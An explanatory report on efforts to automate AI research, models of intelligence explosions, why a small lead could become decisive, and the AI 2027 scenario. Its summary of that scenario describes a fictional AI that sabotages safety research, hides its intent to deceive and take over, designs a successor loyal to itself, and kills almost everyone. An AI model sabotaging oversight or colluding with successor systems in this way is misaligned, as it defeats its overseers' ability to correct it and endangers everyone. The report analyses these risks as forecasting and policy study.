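# The Race to Automate AI Research and the Risk of a Fast Takeoff

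## What automating AI research means and how far developers have got

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. This work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Many people call it AI R&D automation, the term used in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Full automation means that the work no longer needs people. No developer has reported getting that far, but several say they are trying, and during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements from their own research teams.

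Automating AI research attracts interest because of a feedback loop in which an AI system helps build a better one, which may then help more with the next. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term to mean different things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, sorted the usages in a July 2026 note. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

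People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, because they define it differently. By the loosest definition it started years ago, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in AP's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By Favaro and Clark's definition it has not started. METR's researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask how strong the feedback is. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), sensibly adds that the improvement has to last into the next round. A model that finds a better answer by thinking longer does not meet this condition, because the model itself has not changed.

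In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a fast takeoff takes months or less.

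### The argument

Put together, these ideas give a reason to fear the race as well as the technology:

1. Leading developers are competing to automate AI research.
2. They can succeed.
3. Success would make AI progress explode.
4. An explosion would make even a small lead decisive, and the prospect of this sharpens the competition.
5. Competition leads developers to neglect safety.

Someone can accept most of these premises and still reject the conclusion, for example because they think automated research would speed up progress only modestly. The rest of this section examines the first two premises, and the following sections examine the others.

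### Who is trying to automate research

OpenAI has set the most explicit goals for automating AI research. In the autumn of 2025 it set a goal of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, reported that the company had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. An intern in this sense carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is a much lower bar than the word "researcher" suggests. OpenAI also wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". That is in some tension with its target date for an automated researcher, which is the main thing such self-improvement would require.

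According to AP, Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", with people less and less involved. He said he expected full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Anthropic has given no date. Not every large developer describes the same ambition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has written that he wants systems "within limits" and without a high degree of autonomy.

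Evidence on Chinese developers is more limited and concerns plans more than results. In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The roadmap shows interest in self-improving AI, but it doesn't show how much research AI already does at any Chinese company.

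Journalists call this a race. Booth (2026) used the word for OpenAI and Anthropic in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, and Perrigo (2026) noted in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that both companies are also warning of the dangers. The stated targets show that several developers aim to reach the same goal at about the same time, but it is harder to tell from a target date whether each one is hurrying because of the others.

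### How much of the work AI systems do

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth. In total, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

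eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human workday, often several at once. This figure includes time when an agent is running but making no progress, so it doesn't mean that each person gained the equivalent of three extra researchers.

The share of code written by AI has a similar weakness. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. At Google the share is above 75%, but the same survey by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) puts the share of code changes that involved little human interaction at only 11.9%. AI can evidently write most of the code while people are still involved in most of the changes.

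A more telling measure would count the work that AI completes on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, attempts this by reporting the share of the company's model research and development that Claude "leads". AP explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is very fast growth, even allowing for some looseness in what counts as "most of a task", and sceptics about automation should find it harder to dismiss than any other figure in this area. Roughly three quarters of the work remained under closer human direction.

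Claude gets its best results when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to go 52 times faster. The comparison with humans is still striking, because a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the same task.

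Anthropic has also given agents a whole research project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

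There are some small closed loops outside the companies' own reports, in which a system keeps its improvements. The two examples here don't come close to building a successor. 虎嗅网 describes one, ELITE, which raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6% by rewriting the tools and instructions around the model, without changing the model itself. Another method, Self-Rewriting, had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own parameters. The model gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

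### Choosing what to work on

The main work left to people is making decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The count does not distinguish trivial reminders from ideas that rescued the session, but it suggests that researchers do not usually hand over a day's work and come back in the evening.

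Anthropic has tried to test judgement directly. Its staff picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64%.

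These are moments at which the human had erred, so a model could win with any reasonable suggestion. According to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well. At face value, these rates imply that the model would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers erred in more than about two thirds of their decisions, which they presumably do not. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but a 64% rate on these moments is no evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

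People disagree about how much AI research depends on good taste in choosing problems. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a system can do most of this without such taste. If they are right, current systems lack only a small part of what full automation requires. But if most of the value lies in choosing problems, the same measurements show only that these systems are very capable assistants. Developers have clearly automated large parts of AI research already, but full automation depends on choosing problems well, a skill they have only begun to measure.

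### How much faster research goes

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out how large the overstatement might be, starting from a standard economic model:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β)

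Here *Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows eightfold, everything else stays constant and β is one half, output grows by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and output would grow less if new lines were worth less.

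There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code for the same sort of task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for the middle of that range and allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic highlights over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Even if that is right, nobody was going to spend four years on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5 times as much output per researcher. It leaves out any help with tasks other than coding, so it could also be too low.

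Surveying staff does not solve the problem. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic research employees estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that was due to inexperience with the tools, which is unlikely to be the problem at Anthropic. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the report's staff survey also provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

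Research also speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments need compute, and faster staff do not add any. Informed estimates vary widely on how much faster staff must work before overall progress doubles. A formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives 3.5 times. By the same formula, 2.5 times the output per researcher makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling progress would take about 5 times, and takes Anthropic's own position to imply something like 40.

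The best attempt to measure the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The match with Kwa's formula may be a coincidence, since Kwa's calculation starts from lines of code and METR's from benchmark scores.

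The number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

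Even so, Anthropic's account changed during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of its overall progress. By November it was saying, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

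## Whether fully automated research would make AI progress explode

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but people there still direct most of the research. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could do the research better than people. The economists who have since turned his argument into equations are less sure. Automated researchers could far outnumber human ones, but they would also face harder problems, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress would explode only if the extra researchers more than made up for the added difficulty.

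Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, was an early formal model of takeoff, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Davidson linked AI capabilities to compute and had AI automate tasks gradually. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked more narrowly whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI systems did all the research and no chips could be added. They concluded that it plausibly could. Most later work starts from the same question, because chip factories take years to build, while developers can use better software almost immediately.

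### The condition for acceleration

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is software quality, for instance how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the β in Kwa's formula, which was a share of working time.)

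While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(λ−β). This rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

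The return to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth slows but doesn't stop.

The doubtful step is making *E* proportional to *A*. This is reasonable when AI becomes cheaper to run, because developers can then run more AI researchers. But when training improves, they get smarter researchers instead, and it isn't clear how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. If that is false, gains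 in intelligence may contribute more to research than the equation predicts.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements currently double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. The pace is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take:

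4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while the standard theory caps λ at 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at about 1.39, then β is about 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. The tenfold rise then takes about 23 months, so progress still explodes without the unusual λ, but more slowly.

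A lower *r* has a much larger effect. If *r* is 0.7 and λ is 1, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the sixth takes about 20 months.

The example starts from today's pace, so it also leaves out the large one-off jump in research labour that full automation could bring before the loop has gone round once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, and most of those researchers might have nothing useful to do. Still, a large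 enough jump could compress years of progress into months even with *r* below 1, though progress would then slow.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data. When software quality and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms gives an *r* of 1.07, which is barely enough for progress to accelerate.

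Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made some of the most widely used estimates for Epoch AI in 2025, counting the authors who had published in a field as a stand-in for research labour. Davidson and Thomas Houlden looked at computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues at computer chess. Tadepalli collected the results:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
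| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill also studied a third field, for which Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71. Most central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values both above and below 1. The clearest exception is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the field that matters most here.

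Compute grew very quickly over the years that estimate covers, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on that growth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, they estimated that innovations between 2012 and 2023 made training 6,930 times more efficient at frontier scale, but only about 2.6 times more efficient when gains that depend on scale are excluded. If software improved only at that slower rate, Tadepalli's formula would give an *r* of about 0.1. That is too low, because a developer whose compute stopped growing would still have an enormous amount of it and could use innovations that work at that scale. But the result suggests that the historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed compute, perhaps by a lot.

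Most estimates also err in the other direction, because they count improvements to the main training run but leave out those to later training and to the tools built around a model. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Nobody has a good way to work out how far these errors cancel out. An *r* somewhat above 1 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak.

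### What could hold progress back

**Compute for experiments.** The equation has no term for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run their experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, if experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

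Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This doesn't help if experiments have to grow along with frontier models, because the same algorithms make frontier training more efficient in the same proportion. A better reply is that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this more reliably. Nobody knows whether they could do it well enough, and this is the most serious gap in the case for an explosion.

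**Data.** Chan and colleagues say that after 2028, new internet text will probably appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Developers have got round this in mathematics and coding by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Much of AI research can use the same method, since an agent can test whether a change helped. Biology often can't use it, because the check is a slow laboratory experiment.

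Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. The researchers also expect spurts of progress that eventually end. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

**Tasks that AI can't do.** Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. The job then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so research goes about 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times faster.

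Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model relaxes this with a number σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, the ceiling on research is (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is tenfold when σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law, and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Whether the last 10% of tasks is a severe obstacle therefore depends on σ.

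Full automation removes this obstacle by definition, so the obstacle matters mainly before that point. Tadepalli finds that an explosion can start before AI takes over the last human task, provided that automation spreads to new tasks quickly and AI quickly gets cheaper to run. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and his model leaves out experimental compute. More usefully, he finds that the cost of running AI was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

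**Long training runs.** A frontier training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles about every two weeks once the pace of progress has risen tenfold. At that pace, either each three-month run would have to deliver six or seven doublings, or developers would have to find most improvements without a new run. They can improve an existing model through further training, and more efficient training should shorten new runs, but nobody knows how much either can help.

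### Ord's objection

Taken literally, the worked example fits infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, at which point software quality becomes infinite. Nobody expects this to happen, and the usual view is that the equation describes part of the growth well and then stops being accurate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the equation is misleading even before then, because it treats improvement as continuous when it comes in rounds.

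He lets *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th round, meaning the time from one AI system to its improved successor. If *T*ₙ never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total on that date is still finite, however large the improvements are.

An asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generations lasting a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, would all fit within one year. But if the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, even though the generation times shrink towards zero.

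Ord writes the exponent 1+λ−β as *r*, but this section calls it *p* to avoid confusion. In the continuous model, *p* is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1, and this always leads to an asymptote, but it never does so when progress happens in rounds of fixed length. With *p* = 2, for example, fixed-length rounds make capability grow as a double exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity.

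Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes a model good, and better pretraining takes months. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up from an exponential at human speed to a faster exponential at machine speed, and later level off.

This is a good objection to the idea that progress would become infinite, but it is a weak objection to an explosion, since years of progress can fit into months without anything going to infinity. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers, and Eth and Davidson did not propose that training times could shrink forever. But Ord's argument does limit what we can infer from *r*. An *r* above 1 shows that progress is accelerating for now, but how far it accelerates depends on how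 short the rounds can get, which historical estimates of *r* do not measure.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a one-point rise in the index must raise research effort by at least 15% for this self-improvement to sustain itself.

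The 15% comes from requiring the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. The third is how much the index rises as algorithms improve, about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. With the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

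They then estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as staff reported in the survey described earlier, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop looks well short of sustaining itself.

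The margin is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all kinds of improvement. Using that estimate instead of threefold growth roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. But OpenAI's research compute for coding agents has been growing very fast, so research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. In METR's note, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose". It can't rule out that the loop is strong enough and shows only that the available data don't yet demonstrate this.

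### Adding chips and the wider economy

Developers would keep buying chips, although holding the number fixed simplifies the question. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing technology, and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower, because they need factories.

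In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these loops together with the money that a growing economy puts back into research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity, their term for growth to infinity in finite time, within six years. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector is also enough to make growth explosive. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

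These thresholds are low partly because the model lets plentiful AI work make up for scarce human work, which rules out most of the bottlenecks described above. The paper acknowledges this and shows that fast enough automation of new tasks could overcome those bottlenecks. It also points out that even if growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, output could take many decades to take off if the feedback is only just strong enough.

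## Why a small lead could become decisive

The faster AI improves, the more a head start matters. At today's pace, a developer three months behind the leader has a slightly worse product. If the leader's progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A developer that expects such a speedup has more reason to hurry than it would under ordinary competition. It also has reason to fear any rival that expects the same, even if both are wrong.

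Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, three months behind. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of:

2^(3/4.5) ≈ 1.6

If the leader's pace rises tenfold, its software doubles every 0.45 months. After three months at that pace, the rival has only reached the point where the fast period began, and the leader is ahead by:

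2^(3/0.45) ≈ 100

The result depends heavily on both the pace of progress and the length of the lag. If progress were twice as fast as today, a three-month lag would amount to a factor of about 2.5. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lag would amount to a factor of 100, and a one-month lag to a factor of about 5.

The example assumes the rival neither catches up nor falls further behind, and the leader can make nearly seven doublings before it runs out of improvements. It also compares only software. A factor of 100 means the leader gets 100 times as much research from the same chips, and nobody knows how much military or economic power that would bring.

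The factor also does not last by itself. If the leader reaches a ceiling, the rival catches up three months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader does something with lasting effects in the meantime. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Some American politicians already talk as if the winner will take everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by a US congressional commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. But they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They point out that the winner gains nothing if it can't control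 what it has built.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story about such a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Its American competitors start three to nine months behind, and in mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. The story expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

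| Date in the story | Multiplier | OpenBrain's best system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1, a capable but scatterbrained coder |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3, better than any human at coding |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research |
| August 2027 | 25 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research |

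These multipliers are lower than one might expect from the amount of labour. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments and research judgement are bottlenecks. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so June's algorithmic multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

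In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. The theft brings DeepCent close to OpenBrain, but DeepCent has half as much compute and can't keep pace. By August it is two months behind, and AI speeds up its research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain.

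OpenBrain then finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging the work, and tools that read its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it. The company's leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

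In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development, and the United States refuses because it is winning. Officials come to depend on Agent-5, which helps them build an economy of robots and an enormous arsenal. In 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, but it serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

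In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the Agent-4 copies' shared memory, and investigators catch them contradicting one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement that has to reason in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead because the replacement speeds up research 20-fold, where Agent-4 had reached 70-fold. The government compensates by merging the American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Later models are safe and superhuman, and the story again ends in a deal with China, but this time the American AI is loyal to the people in charge of it.

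The writers chose the multipliers, the lag and the votes, so none of this is evidence that a lead would be decisive. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly go five times faster or slower. The story is more useful as an illustration of how a small lead can cause trouble. OpenBrain values its two-month lead too much to give it up willingly, but two months isn't long enough for it to be sure that its AI is safe. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving the safety problem within a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

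### Revised forecasts and objections

The scenario's title misled many readers about the forecast dates. When it came out, its writers thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AI to overtake people, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task was 2028, and he later moved it to 2030.

Forecasts moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In a later update, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. AI's contribution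 to research has lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters now think it started out smaller than they had believed.

The value of a lead depends more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. AI 2027 depicts a nine-month move from superhuman coding to superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that his median for roughly the same period was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. The AI Futures Project has since made its model more realistic by requiring a training run before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

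In the best-known critique, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attacks the model behind the dates. Lifland accepts some of the technical points and changed the model in response, but thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The original model relied heavily on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project itself now calls that approach's weaknesses "huge". It isn't clear what time horizon would amount to automating coding, and forecasts vary greatly with how sharply forecasters assume the trend will bend upwards.

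Other critics complain that the story works as an advertisement for OpenAI, because OpenBrain is so far ahead of everyone else. This criticism is fair for the American competitors, which hardly matter to the plot, but less fair for China, since DeepCent catches up in one of the endings.

### Keeping the best systems in-house

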